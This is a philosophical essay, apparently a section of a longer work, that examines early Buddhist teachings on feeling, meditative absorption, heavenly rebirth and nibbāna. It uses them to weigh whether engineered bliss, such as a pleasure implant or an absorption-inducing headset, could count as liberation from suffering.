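The Buddha also says that whatever is felt is included in suffering, which seems to go further than the leper story and make every feeling a form of suffering. In *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36*, a monk asks him how this fits with his teaching that there are three kinds of feeling, one of them pleasant. The Buddha replies that he was referring to the impermanence of formations, meaning all things that depend on conditions. Formations, including feelings, are subject to destruction, fading away and change.

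In the saying, feeling counts as suffering because it is impermanent, not because pleasure hurts. The old commentary reasons that impermanence amounts to death and no suffering is worse than death. Bodhi finds this unconvincing. In his view, all feeling is suffering because what doesn't last "cannot provide stable happiness and security".

Bodhi's explanation depends on whether a person can rely on a feeling, rather than on whether its end is painful. Dhammadinnā describes pleasant feeling as "pleasant in remaining, & painful in changing", and painful feeling as painful in remaining and pleasant in changing. If the painful end of a pleasure made the pleasure a kind of suffering, the pleasant end of a toothache would make the toothache a kind of happiness. Bodhi's explanation avoids this conclusion because nobody can build a secure happiness on a toothache or on its going away.

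Pearce can accept nearly all of this and deny only that a lack of security counts as suffering when it never feels bad, so the disagreement here is about what the word *dukkha* means.

The saying is also weaker evidence against engineered bliss than it first appears, because it applies to arahants, whose feelings are as impermanent as anyone else's. Yet the Buddha says that a monk who has abandoned the three tendencies "has made an end to suffering". An arahant's pleasure on a warm morning must therefore be *dukkha* in the sense that it won't last, but no longer part of the suffering that craving brings. The man with the raised baseline might enjoy the same morning just as much, and his pleasure won't last either, but he still clings to it. With a good enough treatment, he might live to ninety without discovering that he does.

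## Why meditative absorption is not liberation in the early texts

The wearer of the absorption inducer has a better claim to liberation than the man with the raised baseline, because her pleasure doesn't come from the senses and the Buddha recommended it. But he denied that absorption was liberation.

### Five claims to nibbāna here and now

The Buddha's plainest denial that absorption is liberation comes in the *Brahmajāla Sutta*, where he goes through sixty-two mistaken views about the self and the world. Five of them are claims about "nibbāna here and now". The Buddha also taught that people can reach nibbāna in this life, so the mistake must lie in what the speakers take nibbāna to be. In Bodhi's translation, they speak in turn, each correcting the one before.

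| What the speaker takes nibbāna to be | What the next speaker says is wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| Enjoying the pleasures of the five senses | They are impermanent, and grief and despair follow when they change |
| The first absorption | Directed thought continues, which is coarse |
| The second absorption | Rapture keeps the mind exhilarated, which is coarse |
| The third absorption | The mind is still concerned with happiness, which is coarse |
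| The fourth absorption | Nobody objects |

The man who argues for the first absorption has the best objection. He says that sense pleasures change and that people grieve when they do, but he never applies this to absorption, which also ends. The speakers after him object to coarseness instead of impermanence. The final position is no longer hedonistic, because the fourth absorption contains only neutral feeling, and anyone who wanted as much pleasant feeling as possible would have stopped sooner.

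All five assume that there is a self that reaches nibbāna. Each objector says he doesn't deny the self the previous speaker described, and disputes only what would satisfy it.

The Buddha replies that these claims are "only the agitation and vacillation of those who are immersed in craving", and that nobody could have the feeling behind them without contact. He doesn't propose a finer state. In *The Brahmā Net*, Thanissaro's translation of the same discourse, the Buddha then traces the sequence from contact to feeling, craving and clinging, and on to birth, ageing and despair. A man who comes out of the third absorption and longs to return to it is in the same position as the girl with the mango.

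Bodhi (1978), in *The All-Embracing Net of Views*, explains how craving could produce a doctrine. Someone adopts a view because it satisfies a wish. He enjoys holding it and enjoys winning converts even more, and this pleasure makes him hold it more firmly. Suppose a woman takes off the headset after an hour in the first absorption, tells her friends that she has found nirvana, and enjoys how impressed they are. On Bodhi's account, she can now cling to a doctrine as well as an absorption.

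This may not refute anyone, since why somebody believes a claim is usually a separate matter from whether it is true. Stephen Evans has complained that the Buddha never states a criterion for finding the views faulty. Anālayo (2010), in *The 'Sixty-two Views'*, answers that the criterion is the need to get beyond the sequence of contact, feeling and craving. That would be a weak reply to some of the other views, since a man who craves an infinite universe could still be right about its size. It is a much better reply to these five speakers, because they claim to have reached the end of suffering. If suffering comes from craving, a speaker who craves the state he praises is evidence against his own claim. A hedonist would deny that suffering comes from craving.

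Anālayo compared the Pali version with Chinese and Tibetan ones and found that they agree closely on these five claims. He thinks the discourse is mainly an analysis of how views arise, so nobody should assume that ancient India had a school for each absorption. He is struck by how many of the views begin in meditation, and Thanissaro counts twenty. A meditator who perceives something without limit concludes that the universe is infinite, while one whose perception stays limited concludes that it is finite. As Bodhi notes, both can claim to have seen the truth directly. A blissful hour under the headset would be an equally poor guide to whether suffering had ended for good.

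### The two teachers and the rose-apple tree

The Buddha himself had looked for liberation in meditative states. In the *Ariyapariyesanā Sutta*, he tells his monks that after leaving home he studied with Āḷāra Kālāma, whose teaching went as far as the formless attainment of nothingness. He soon learned to recite the doctrine, guessed that Āḷāra was speaking from experience, and practised until he reached the same attainment. Āḷāra invited him to help lead the community, but he left because he judged that the teaching led only to rebirth in the corresponding heaven.

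He then went to Uddaka, the son of Rāma, who taught the state Rāma had attained, neither perception nor non-perception. He reached that too, and Uddaka offered him leadership of the whole community. He left again because neither teacher's attainment led to dispassion or to nibbāna. He never says that either man had deceived him or that the attainments were unreal.

The future Buddha then fasted and practiced other painful exercises, until the memory of his boyhood absorption made him question his fear of pleasure. Arbel (2015), in *The Liberative Role of Jhānic Joy (Pīti) and Pleasure (Sukha)*, translates his account of the memory. He had been sitting in the cool shade of a rose-apple tree while his father worked, and had entered the absorption apparently without any technique. He decided that this was the path to awakening. When he then ate some rice porridge, his five ascetic companions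 were disgusted and concluded that he had gone back to luxury.

It is odd that the memory of the first absorption struck Gotama as a discovery, since it is the lowest of the meditative states and he had already mastered two of the highest. If the formless attainments build on the four absorptions, he must have passed through the first many times while studying with Āḷāra. Perhaps he knew the state well and only now saw what it was good for. But Arbel agrees with the scholar Alexander Wynne that the early texts connect the formless attainments with other exercises, not with the four absorptions. In that case, his teachers may never have taught him the first absorption.

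### Warnings for skilled meditators

Several discourses contain warnings for people who can already enter absorption. In the *Sallekha Sutta*, the Buddha considers a monk who enters the absorptions and thinks he is practising "effacement", the wearing away of his faults. The Buddha says he isn't, and calls the four absorptions pleasant ways of living here and now and the formless attainments peaceful ones. Effacement includes refraining from cruelty when other people are cruel. The wearer of the headset could likewise spend an hour a day in the first absorption and still be cruel to her sister.

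In the *Aṭṭhakanāgara Sutta*, a householder named Dasama asks Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, whether the Buddha taught any one thing that could free a person. Ānanda gives him eleven. For instance, a monk can enter the first absorption and consider that it is constructed by his own intention and that all such things cease. If he holds steadily to this insight, he may reach complete liberation. He can do the same with the other three absorptions, boundless loving-kindness and several further states.

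Ānanda is both warning Dasama that absorption won't last and telling him what to do about it, because seeing that it won't last frees the meditator. The wearer of the headset might notice more easily than a monk that her absorption was constructed, because she pressed the button that started it.

Absorption can also make people conceited. In the *Sappurisa Sutta*, the Buddha describes a man who reaches the first absorption and looks down on those who haven't. He lists this man with people who are proud of their family or their learning.

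In the *Āneñjasappāya Sutta*, Ānanda asks whether a monk who has reached a very refined equanimity is certain to attain nibbāna. The Buddha says that one such monk might and another might not, because some delight in the equanimity and come to depend on it. When Ānanda asks what such a monk is clinging to, the Buddha names the state of neither perception nor non-perception and calls it the best thing to cling to. That state contains no pleasant feeling, yet a monk can still cling to it. Redesigning the headset to skip the pleasant absorptions and go straight to equanimity would therefore not solve the problem.

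The early texts still encourage absorption. In the *Laṭukikopama Sutta*, the Buddha tells the monk Udāyin that meditators should pursue and develop its pleasure, not fear it. Arbel points out that the Buddha expected rival ascetics to accuse his followers of living for pleasure. He told his followers to reply that four kinds of devotion to pleasure, the four absorptions, lead to nibbāna.

Arbel also retells the Buddha's argument with some Jain ascetics, who believed that pleasure comes only through pain. If pleasure could be gained through pleasure, they said, King Bimbisāra would gain it, since he lived in greater pleasure than the Buddha. The Buddha asks whether the king could sit for seven days without moving or speaking and feel nothing but happiness. They admit that he couldn't, and the Buddha says that he can do so himself.

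The Buddha tells Udāyin that each absorption is not enough and that a monk should give it up for the next, all the way up to the cessation attainment. It is therefore a mistake for a monk to fear absorption or to stop there.

### What absorption is for

Absorption is mainly useful for temporarily clearing away five hindrances: sensual desire, ill will, sluggishness, restlessness with remorse, and doubt. In passages that Arbel collects, the Buddha compares these hindrances to impurities that make gold too brittle to work, and compares being free of them to getting out of debt or prison.

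Pleasure helps with this. One passage she translates describes a monk who begins with "wise attention". He becomes glad and then joyful, his body grows calm, he feels pleasure, and his mind steadies. Then he sees things as they are, loses his fascination with them and becomes free. Pleasant feeling leads to craving in the sequence that starts with contact, but here it leads to concentration, apparently because the monk was paying the right kind of attention from the start.

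The hindrances can return afterwards because, as Bodhi notes, absorption suspends the defilements without removing them. Buddhist tradition counts ten fetters that tie a person to further existence. Someone who has broken the five lower ones, which include sensual lust and ill will, still has to break lust for existence in the realm of form, lust for formless existence, conceit, restlessness and ignorance. The first two of these are attachments to the sort of experience that absorption provides and to the corresponding heavens. A better headset could not remove them by deepening the absorption, because a person with these fetters still wants deeper absorption.

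### Does absorption already contain insight?

Many teachers in the modern vipassanā movement, which spread insight meditation among monks and lay people, hold that absorption cannot liberate by itself. They can appeal to Buddhaghosa, who treats absorption as complete concentration on a single object, such as a coloured disc. A mind fixed on one unchanging object cannot observe how experience changes, so insight has to wait until the meditator leaves absorption. The old commentaries also describe "dry insight" arahants, who reach liberation without the four absorptions.

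Some teachers go further. Arbel quotes the Thai monk Buddhadāsa as saying that "deep concentration is a major obstacle to insight practice", and Ajahn Dhammadaro warns that it can lead to clinging to bliss. But Pa Auk Sayadaw, a Burmese teacher, prefers his students to master absorption first, and lets them go on without it only if they have tried hard and failed.

Arbel thinks the vipassanā view misunderstands absorption. On her reading of the discourses, a monk enters the first absorption by letting go of sensual desire and other unwholesome states, not by concentrating on a disc. He first trains in ethics, restraint and mindfulness, and he can let go of the unwholesome states because he has seen what they are like. He still hears and sees in absorption, but nothing he hears or sees captivates him. She adds that the discourses never mention an arahant who had not attained the four absorptions.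 Arbel (2017) defends the same view at book length in *Early Buddhist Meditation*.

Arbel's best evidence is a conversation with Mahānāma, a lay follower who can't understand why greed still overcomes him when he knows that it defiles the mind. The Buddha tells him that sensual pleasure may still entice him, however clearly he sees its dangers, until he has known a joy and pleasure apart from sensuality, or something more peaceful than that. Arbel concludes that people give up an old pleasure only after experiencing a better one for some time. Everyone has moments of joy that don't depend on the senses, she says, but they are too brief to loosen the attachment to sensual pleasure.

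The *Brahmajāla Sutta* is hard to reconcile with Arbel's view that absorption embodies insight. The Buddha describes a man who argues for the first absorption, and uses the standard description of him as secluded from sense pleasures and unwholesome states. He then says that this man and the others whose views he lists are immersed in craving. On Arbel's view, the man should have understood more. Arbel could reply that he had some insight, since he rejects sense pleasures as impermanent, but lacked insight into the self. That seems a good reply, but it means that the insight in the first absorption is only partial.

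The memory of the rose-apple tree also poses a difficulty, because there is no mention of the young Gotama having trained in mindfulness. Mahānāma's case can also support the opposing view. The Buddha allows that a person may see the dangers of sensual pleasure clearly without having known the joy of absorption, so some kind of insight can come first. An editor's note to Arbel's paper cites passages in which a meditator needs both calm and insight.

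Anālayo (2021), in *The Interplay Between Meditation Theory and Practice*, describes the belief that absorption is indispensable, or even liberating in itself, as one that developed over time in meditation traditions. Polak, in *How Was Liberating Insight Related to the Development of the Four Jhānas*, is closer to Arbel and treats liberating insight as an intrinsic quality of absorption, but he concedes that the discourses contain discrepancies on this point that may be impossible to reconcile. The conversation with Mahānāma makes it hard to dismiss absorption as just a concentration exercise. But it is even harder to find a passage in which absorption alone completes the path. Arbel doesn't claim that there is one, and she places the final destruction of the defilements after the fourth absorption.

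### What the headset would do

Both sides would therefore deny that an hour under the headset had liberated anyone. Buddhadāsa would presumably say that the wearer had taken a pleasant rest and learned nothing. A teacher closer to Buddhaghosa could be more welcoming, because the wearer's mind would be steady for a time afterwards. If she used that time to develop insight by examining what she had just experienced, as Ānanda advised, the headset might have saved her years of training in concentration.

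Arbel would have to question the stipulation that the inducer puts its wearer in exactly the same state as a trained monk. If that state consists partly in having seen through sensual desire and let it go, a machine that produced only joy, bodily pleasure and a quiet mind would produce an imitation. She says that such joys may resemble those of absorption without being identical to them. To produce the real state, a machine would have to give its wearer an hour of insight on demand, which would make it a far more ambitious device and in some ways closer to the craving remover.

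If Arbel is right, a woman who spent long sessions in genuine absorption should gradually lose interest in the pleasure implant, whereas if Dhammadaro's warning is right, she should want more and more time under the headset. Anyone testing this would first have to specify which absorption the headset induced, because Buddhists have understood absorption as states of very different depth (*A Brief History of Buddhist Absorption*, 2020).

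Both predictions could also be true of the same woman. In a discourse that Arbel cites, the Buddha compares the joy of the first two absorptions to a fire that burns without grass or wood, because it doesn't depend on the pleasures of the senses. A monk who has learned to enter absorption needs no equipment to do it. The woman might no longer care about food or sex, but she would still need her headset, and she would be furious if her brother broke it.

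## Long-lived gods and the limits of heavenly happiness

The woman's headset might break next week, but Buddhist cosmology describes gods (*devas*) whose bliss outlasts a world. The Buddha thought most of them still had a problem. They are born and die like everyone else, and a human being can become one. They are the closest thing in the early texts to the people Pearce would like us to become.

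The lower heavens offer sensory pleasures. In *The Four Planes of Existence in Theravada Buddhism*, the Thai philosopher Na-Rangsi (1976) describes a heaven whose gods create whatever they wish to enjoy, and a higher one where attendants learn what the gods want and create it for them. The gods in the higher heaven do even less to get their pleasure than the owner of the pleasure implant, who has to touch a switch. They live for 16,000 heavenly years, or about 9.2 billion human years, since one heavenly day equals 1,600 human years.

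Above these are the heavens that correspond to the absorptions, where happiness doesn't depend on the senses.

### How long the bliss lasts

In Bodhi's translation of *Difference (1)*, the Buddha explains how people reach these heavens. Someone enters an absorption, relishes it, desires it and finds satisfaction in it. If he often dwells in it and hasn't lost it when he dies, he joins the gods of the matching heaven. The table compares the lifespans in this discourse with those Na-Rangsi reports from the *Vibhaṅga*, a book of the Abhidhamma, the systematic part of the Theravāda scriptures. Where the *Vibhaṅga* has three figures, they are for three ranks of gods at that level.

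| Absorption | Gods of the matching heaven | Lifespan in the discourse | Lifespans in the *Vibhaṅga* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Brahmā's company | 1 eon | 1/3, 1/2 or 1 eon |
| Second | Streaming radiance | 2 eons | 2, 4 or 8 eons |
| Third | Refulgent glory | 4 eons | 16, 32 or 64 eons |
| Fourth | Great fruit | 500 eons | 500 eons |

A second translation of the discourse, *Mental Absorption (1)*, gives the same four lifespans. The *Vibhaṅga* agrees with the discourse on the lifespans in the fourth heaven and in the top rank of the first. But in the *Vibhaṅga* the gods of streaming radiance, the highest rank at their level, live eight eons, while in the discourse they live two. At the third level, even the lowest rank in the *Vibhaṅga* lives longer than the gods in the discourse. The old commentary suggests that the Buddha meant the lowest rank at that level, but Bodhi points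 out that the same commentary ranks the gods of refulgent glory highest. The mismatch is less surprising if, as *Cosmology and meditation* explains, Buddhists did not try to organize their scattered cosmological details into a system until the Abhidharma period.

The gods' exact lifespans matter little, because all are finite and even the shortest is enormous. When a monk asked how long an eon was, the Buddha told him to imagine a mountain of solid rock, a league in each direction, and a man who strokes it with a fine cloth once every hundred years. The mountain would wear away before the eon ended.

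The gods with the longest lives in the table have neutral feeling, and those with pleasant feeling live much shorter lives. Lives in the formless heavens are longer still. The future Buddha left his teachers Āḷāra and Uddaka even though, by the *Vibhaṅga*'s figures, the attainment Āḷāra taught him leads to 60,000 eons of peace and the one he learned from Uddaka leads to 84,000.

In the discourse, two people can reach the same heaven by the same absorption and live there equally long. The ordinary person then goes to hell, an animal birth or the realm of afflicted spirits, while the Buddha's trained disciple attains final nibbāna without leaving heaven. Both are described as relishing and desiring the absorption, so the ordinary person falls because he lacks the disciple's training, not because he enjoyed the absorption.

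The old commentary explains that he goes to hell in some later life, and only because he isn't yet free of the deeds that lead there, not as a punishment for his bliss. Tan (2005), who translates another of the discourses used here in *Brahma,nimantanika Sutta*, takes a harsher view in his notes on a companion discourse. He writes that people who reach heaven through loving-kindness and compassion will land in the subhuman realms when their good karma runs out. That seems too strong as a general rule, since in the *Brahmajāla Sutta* the Buddha describes gods who die out of a heaven, return as human beings and become ascetics.

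For a god, rebirth as a human may even be an improvement. Na-Rangsi says that a god's "realm of happiness" means rebirth as a human being, who can then come to trust the Buddha's teaching.

### Baka, who thought it would last forever

Someone who lives for an eon could easily conclude that he will never die. In the *Brahmanimantanikasutta*, a discourse published on dhamma.gift, the Buddha reads the mind of Baka, a high god who thinks that his world is permanent and that there is no escape beyond it. The Buddha appears in Baka's heaven, where Baka welcomes him and repeats the claim. The Buddha tells Baka that he has lapsed into ignorance.

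They then argue about who knows more. The Buddha grants that Baka rules a thousand worlds, but says there are heavens Baka can't see, including one where he used to live. Baka died there, among the gods of streaming radiance, and reappeared in his present heaven, where he has been so long that he has forgotten the earlier one. His old heaven corresponds to the second absorption and his present one to the first, so he has already fallen to a lower heaven once. Baka offers to prove his power by vanishing, but fails. The Buddha then vanishes, and the assembled gods hear only his voice.

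Nothing in the story suggests that Baka is unhappy. He thinks his heaven is permanent because nothing has changed for as long as he can remember, but his memory doesn't go back to the last change. The tempter Māra speaks through one of the minor gods. According to the introduction to *The Brahmā Invitation*, another translation, Māra wants to keep Baka in his power by leaving his mistaken opinion in place. A note on dhamma.gift takes Māra to stand for craving. On that reading, craving can hold Baka as firmly when he is content as when he is miserable. The story isn't unique to Theravāda, since Tan lists a parallel in the *Madhyama Āgama*, a collection that survives in Chinese.

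Another high god is less contented. In Bodhi's translation of the *Brahmajāla Sutta*, he is the first to arrive in an empty palace when a new world forms. He feeds on rapture and glows with his own light, but after a very long time alone he becomes dissatisfied and agitated, and wishes for company. Just then, other beings happen to die in a higher heaven and are reborn with him, and he concludes that he created them. Pearce could reply that competent engineering would have removed the loneliness. Still, the god has abundant rapture and wants something else, much as King Koravya did.

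### When heaven is the wrong place to be born

In *Inopportune Moments*, also on dhamma.gift, the Buddha lists eight circumstances in which nobody can live the spiritual life. The fourth is birth in "a certain order of long-lived devas". The others include being born in hell, as an animal or among the afflicted spirits, living in a remote province that monks and nuns never visit, being too stupid to follow the teaching, and living when no Buddha has taught.

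The old commentary identifies these gods as the gods without perception, who are unconscious. A translator's note adds the formless gods, who have no bodies and so can't hear anyone teach. They therefore can't reach even stream-entry, the first stage of awakening. On either reading, the gods can't practise because they can't receive the teaching. The discourse doesn't say that they are too comfortable to practise.

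Many other gods can hear the Buddha's teaching. Na-Rangsi recounts the belief that the Buddha went to heaven to teach the Abhidhamma to his mother, who had died a week after his birth. He taught her in a heaven lower than her own because gods from both higher and lower heavens could attend there.

### The gods without perception

These gods have a body but "no conscious experience at all", in the words of 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon. Na-Rangsi says that such a being stays "like a motionless stone" for 500 eons. A meditator is reborn this way by becoming dispassionate towards perception itself and then dying in the fourth absorption. The early texts value dispassion highly, but this meditator has treated experience itself as the problem and left the causes of rebirth in place. 84000 notes that meditators can reach this state without being noble ones, people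 who have reached at least the first stage of awakening.

The state ends as soon as perception arises. The Buddha describes one of these gods who is reborn as a human, becomes an ascetic and trains his memory until he can recall the moment perception arose. He can recall nothing before it, so he wrongly concludes that the self and the world came into being by chance. He is also as liable to suffer as other people, despite having spent 500 eons without pain.

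If suffering is just bad feeling, those eons are a complete success while they last. A Buddhist can answer that the god's return shows they were an anaesthetic rather than a cure. But that answer depends on the god returning. The story shows that a pause in experience isn't liberation, however long it lasts, but not what would be missing if the pause never ended.

### Three arguments from heaven

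The stories suggest three objections to engineered bliss, and they have very different force against the pleasure implant and the raised baseline.

The simplest objection is that the bliss ends. This is a strong objection to the implant, whose pleasure stops with the current. It is weaker against the raised baseline, because the gods fall when their lifespan or merit runs out, but the man with the raised baseline isn't using anything up. Pearce can reply that a baseline without pain need never fall. If the treatment lasts until the man dies, he will never experience its loss.

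Baka would have said much the same about himself, so the reply needs better support than a long run of good days. An engineer might have that support if she understood why the treatment was stable, whereas Baka had only his memory. The treated man also knows that he will die. The rest of the objection then depends mostly on whether anything comes after death. If rebirth happens, his treated brain won't go with him. Pearce hopes to treat every sentient creature, which might make even rebirth as an animal pleasant, but his engineers couldn't treat anyone reborn in hell.

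The discourse on the four heavens doesn't claim that getting used to bliss makes the fall worse, in the way that an heiress who loses her money may suffer more than a neighbour who never had any. Its ordinary person suffers in hell because of his deeds. The nearest case is that of the gods "corrupted by play" in the *Brahmajāla Sutta*, who spend so much time laughing and playing that they become forgetful and, as a result, die out of their heaven. Their indulgence causes the fall, but the Buddha doesn't say that it makes their next life worse, and the one whose later life he describes becomes a human ascetic with an excellent memory.

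As a claim about psychology, the argument applies to the implant. Its owner alternates between the best feeling she has ever had and ordinary life, which may seem flat by comparison. The man with the raised baseline does not suffer from this contrast unless his treatment fails.

The last argument, that comfort removes the motive to practise, should be a Buddhist's biggest worry about the raised baseline. The implant's owner still has bad hours that might lead her to look for another way out, though she may just use the switch, while the man with the raised baseline has no bad hours to prompt him. The Buddha's account of his own youth gives this worry some support, since he had to overcome an intoxication with health, youth and life.

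The closest parallel to the man's condition is in *Araka's Instructions*. The Buddha describes a time when people lived for 60,000 years and had only six afflictions: cold, heat, hunger, thirst, and the need to defecate and urinate. A teacher named Araka still told them that life was short. He compared it to a cow being led to slaughter, closer to death with every step, and urged them to live the holy life because nobody who is born escapes death. That reason applies to comfortable people as much as to anyone, though they may not listen.

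None of this need trouble Pearce, because losing the motive to practise is a loss only if there is something left to practise for, and he thinks the treatment has already dealt with that. The argument applies only to people who already accept the Buddhist goal. Even they have no reason to reject the treatment in every case, since the trained disciple spends eons in heaven and still reaches nibbāna. But they might reasonably care whether someone reaches the first stage of awakening before the treatment. That person would be in the disciple's position, whereas someone treated first might hear Araka's teaching and feel no need to act on it.

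## Nibbāna as happiness without feeling

A hedonist can fairly ask what would be better if eons in heaven are not enough. In the short discourse *Unbinding* (the translator's word for nibbāna), Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's two chief disciples, answers by telling a group of monks that nibbāna is pleasant. A monk named Udāyin asks what pleasure there can be without any feeling. Sāriputta replies, "Just that is the pleasure here, my friend: where there is nothing felt."

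Sāriputta argues that there can be pleasure without feeling, working through the absorptions and formless attainments in ascending order. The idea sounds contradictory because most people think of pleasure as a kind of feeling.

### What disturbs a meditator at each level

A monk in the first absorption has withdrawn from sensual pleasures. Sāriputta says that if perceptions of those pleasures keep coming back to him, they afflict him as pain would afflict a healthy person. The Buddha had said that any affliction is *dukkha*, so the monk can tell from his own experience that being without these perceptions is pleasant.

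In the second absorption, directed thought intrudes on the monk. In the third, rapture does, though it was part of the second's appeal. When he reaches infinite space, perceptions of physical form trouble him, and in each of the next three attainments he is troubled by perceptions of the one he has just left. In the cessation attainment, perception and feeling have both stopped, so nothing remains that could intrude. Sāriputta adds that the monk's defilements end completely when he sees with wisdom.

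In the printed Pali editions, what intrudes on the fourth absorption is equanimity, which is puzzling because equanimity belongs to that absorption. A note in *Unbinding* explains that even noticing one's equanimity would disturb the stillness. dhamma.gift's *Nibbāna*, another version of the discourse, instead follows Burmese and Sinhala manuscripts in which "the pleasure connected with equanimity", the pleasure of the third absorption, intrudes. This reading fits the pattern better, and it means that the calmest pleasant feeling in the whole sequence becomes an affliction to someone who has gone beyond it.

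Modern researchers describe the lower steps in a similar way. Ganesan, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* that a meditator who moves up through the first three absorptions typically sheds some undesirable qualities of the previous one. They take this from the meditation literature and did not set out to test it.

In a comment quoted on dhamma.gift, Brahmāli explains how the steps are supposed to support the conclusion. Nibbāna means the extinguishing of suffering, so each partial extinguishing is a partial nibbāna. A monk who has completed eight steps has therefore had eight partial experiences of the nibbāna that Sāriputta recommends.

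### A pleasure that is not a feeling

The Buddha makes the same claim at the end of the *Bahuvedaniya Sutta*, leading up to it with his ranking of the nine meditative states. In the Access to Insight translation, he tells Ānanda nine times that some people would call the pleasure he has just described the highest there is, and each time he refuses to agree. He stops only at the cessation attainment. The ranking also appears, almost word for word, in *Saṁyutta Nikāya 36*.

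The Buddha expects followers of other teachers to ask how he can call the cessation of feeling a pleasure. He tells his own followers to answer that he does not limit pleasure to pleasant feeling, but uses the word wherever pleasure is found.

This makes his position consistent, but it doesn't show that anyone should want the state he is describing. *A Manual of Nibbāna*, a Theravāda handbook, discusses the happiness of enjoyment and the happiness of cessation under separate headings. A woman enjoys a massage while it lasts. When the noisy builders next door finish and leave for good, she is better off every day afterwards, even on days when she doesn't notice the quiet. The happiness of nibbāna is supposed to be more like the quiet than the massage.

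### Does relief need someone to feel it?

Rapture could disturb a monk in the third absorption without having been suffering when he enjoyed it in the second, just as loud music is an affliction to a man trying to sleep but not to the people dancing downstairs. The story of the leper has the same difficulty, because a change in how someone reacts to a thing doesn't show which reaction was right.

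A hedonist can agree with much of what Sāriputta says. He can say that each new state feels better than the last, which is why the old one is unwelcome when it returns. He can say this even of the states with neutral feeling, if he agrees with the carpenter who called neutral feeling a refined pleasure. He need not disagree with Sāriputta until the final step, where feeling stops altogether.

At every earlier step, the monk is still conscious and can find the new state better. In the cessation attainment, nobody is enjoying the relief, so the improvement at each earlier step doesn't show that this last step is also an improvement. In *With Kāmabhū (On the Cessation of Perception & Feeling)*, the monk Kāmabhū tells a householder named Citta that the thought "I have attained the cessation of perception & feeling" doesn't occur to a monk in this state. A monk's earlier training leads him into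 it and out again.

A person can still be better off without feeling better. A patient under general anaesthetic doesn't enjoy her operation, but she is much better off than if she were awake. This comparison helps Sāriputta only when the alternative to feeling nothing is bad. Hardly anyone would choose the anaesthetic over a pleasant afternoon in the garden unless they thought something was wrong with the afternoon. Sāriputta does think so, because the Buddha taught that whatever is felt is included in suffering. His final step depends on that teaching, and a hedonist who rejects it can reasonably stop at the eighth.

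### Corpses, patients and arahants

If the best state is the one with the least disturbance, death and deep anaesthesia seem to be strong candidates, and a machine that ended all feeling would seem to benefit people. The early texts contain two replies to this objection.

One is in *The Greater Set of Questions & Answers*, where the monk Mahā Koṭṭhita asks Sāriputta how a monk in the cessation attainment differs from a dead man. Both have stopped breathing, perceiving and feeling. But the monk still has his vitality and warmth, and his faculties are "exceptionally clear", whereas the dead man has lost his vitality and warmth and his faculties have broken up. Sāriputta says elsewhere in the conversation that vitality must be different from feeling, because otherwise no monk could come out of the state.

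It is less clear whether the monk is conscious. Sāriputta says that a body lies like a log when vitality, heat and consciousness have left it, but as the blogger Jayarava points out, when he compares the monk with the dead man, he mentions clear faculties instead of consciousness. Sāriputta also says that feeling, perception and consciousness cannot be separated, so it seems likely that all three stop together.

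The comparison shows that the monk is alive, but not that he is happy, since the patient is also alive and warm. He differs from her in how he reached this state and in what happens afterwards. Kāmabhū says that tranquillity and insight both help greatly in reaching the attainment, and that the monk's mind afterwards inclines towards seclusion. The old commentary takes "seclusion" to mean nibbāna. The gods without perception also spend a long time without feeling, but they come back as liable to suffer as before.

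The better reply is in the *Itivuttaka*, a collection of short sayings, where the Buddha distinguishes two kinds of nibbāna. In Ireland's translation, a living arahant has the kind "with residue left". His senses still work and he "feels pleasure and pain", but his attachment, hatred and delusion are extinguished. In the kind with no residue, everything he experiences comes to an end, because he no longer delights in any of it.

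*Itivuttaka 44*, another translation of the passage, has "fuel" instead of "residue". Tan, in *Nibbāna,dhātu Sutta*, prefers "residue" as the older sense, but thinks the technical phrase also alludes to the five aggregates, the bodily and mental processes that make up a person. A sermon in Nivane Niveema's *Nibbāna* treats the two kinds as two stages of a fire going out. The flames die down when nobody adds wood, but the fire isn't yet cold.

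An arahant with a toothache has reached nibbāna despite feeling pain, while a patient under anaesthetic feels nothing but has not reached it. Some people who can enter the cessation attainment have not reached nibbāna either. *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) reports Buddhaghosa's rule that only arahants and non-returners can enter this attainment at will, and a non-returner has broken the five lower fetters but not yet the five higher ones.

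| Person | Feeling at the time | Can craving arise later? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary patient under anaesthetic | None | Yes |
| Non-returner in the cessation attainment | None | Yes, for existence in the higher realms |
| Arahant in the cessation attainment | None | No |
| Arahant with a toothache | Painful | No |

An engineer who added cessation to the absorption inducer would therefore have built a very safe anaesthetic. The wearer would feel nothing for an hour, and then her ordinary desires would return, along with a desire for another hour on the device.

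The living arahant also makes Sāriputta's answer harder to understand. If the happiness of nibbāna is the absence of feeling, it is strange that someone can reach nibbāna and go on feeling for forty years. Sāriputta may mean only the cessation attainment and what follows an arahant's death, or he may mean that nibbāna is never itself a feeling, even though the person who has reached it still has feelings. The second reading fits the *Itivuttaka* better, because the end of hatred isn't a sensation.

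### What happens when an arahant dies

The kind of nibbāna with no residue is much harder to describe, and Buddhists have disagreed about it for a very long time.

On one interpretation, nibbāna without feeling is simply extinction. The processes that produced feeling and consciousness stop, and nothing replaces them. The verse that ends the *Itivuttaka* passage supports this interpretation. In Ireland's translation, it describes a nibbāna "wherein all modes of being utterly cease". But in another saying in the collection, the Buddha criticizes people who are disgusted with existence and delight in the thought that death will destroy the self. A defender of extinction can answer that their mistake was to believe in a self that could be destroyed, when all that ends is a process, like a fire going out. Even so, it is hard to call extinction "happiness" if nobody is left to enjoy the relief.

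Others hold that nibbāna is an unconditioned reality. In the saying just before the one about the two kinds, the Buddha states that there is something "not-born" and "not-conditioned", and that without it there would be no escape from what is born and conditioned. The verse calls it everlasting and blissful. Classical Theravāda philosophy accordingly treats nibbāna as something real and not just the absence of defilements. A sceptic can reply that "there is an unconditioned" may mean only that it is possible to become free of conditions, just as "there is an end to debt" doesn't refer to an object. And even if nibbāna is real, that alone does not answer Udāyin, because something can exist and last a long time without doing a dead person any good. Some modern teachers in the Thai forest tradition do speak of a purified mind that survives death, but their critics object that this brings back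 the self under another name.

According to a third interpretation, no description applies to a liberated person after death. In one discourse, the wanderer Vacchagotta asks where such a person is reborn. The Buddha won't say that the person is reborn, not reborn, both or neither. He asks in which direction a fire has gone when it goes out, and Vacchagotta admits that the question doesn't fit. In Ireland's translation, nibbāna is likewise "beyond reasoning". Someone who takes this view can say that Udāyin was wrong to expect an answer in terms of feeling. But "happiness" is a description too, and if no description applies, it is unclear why this one is better than "misery".

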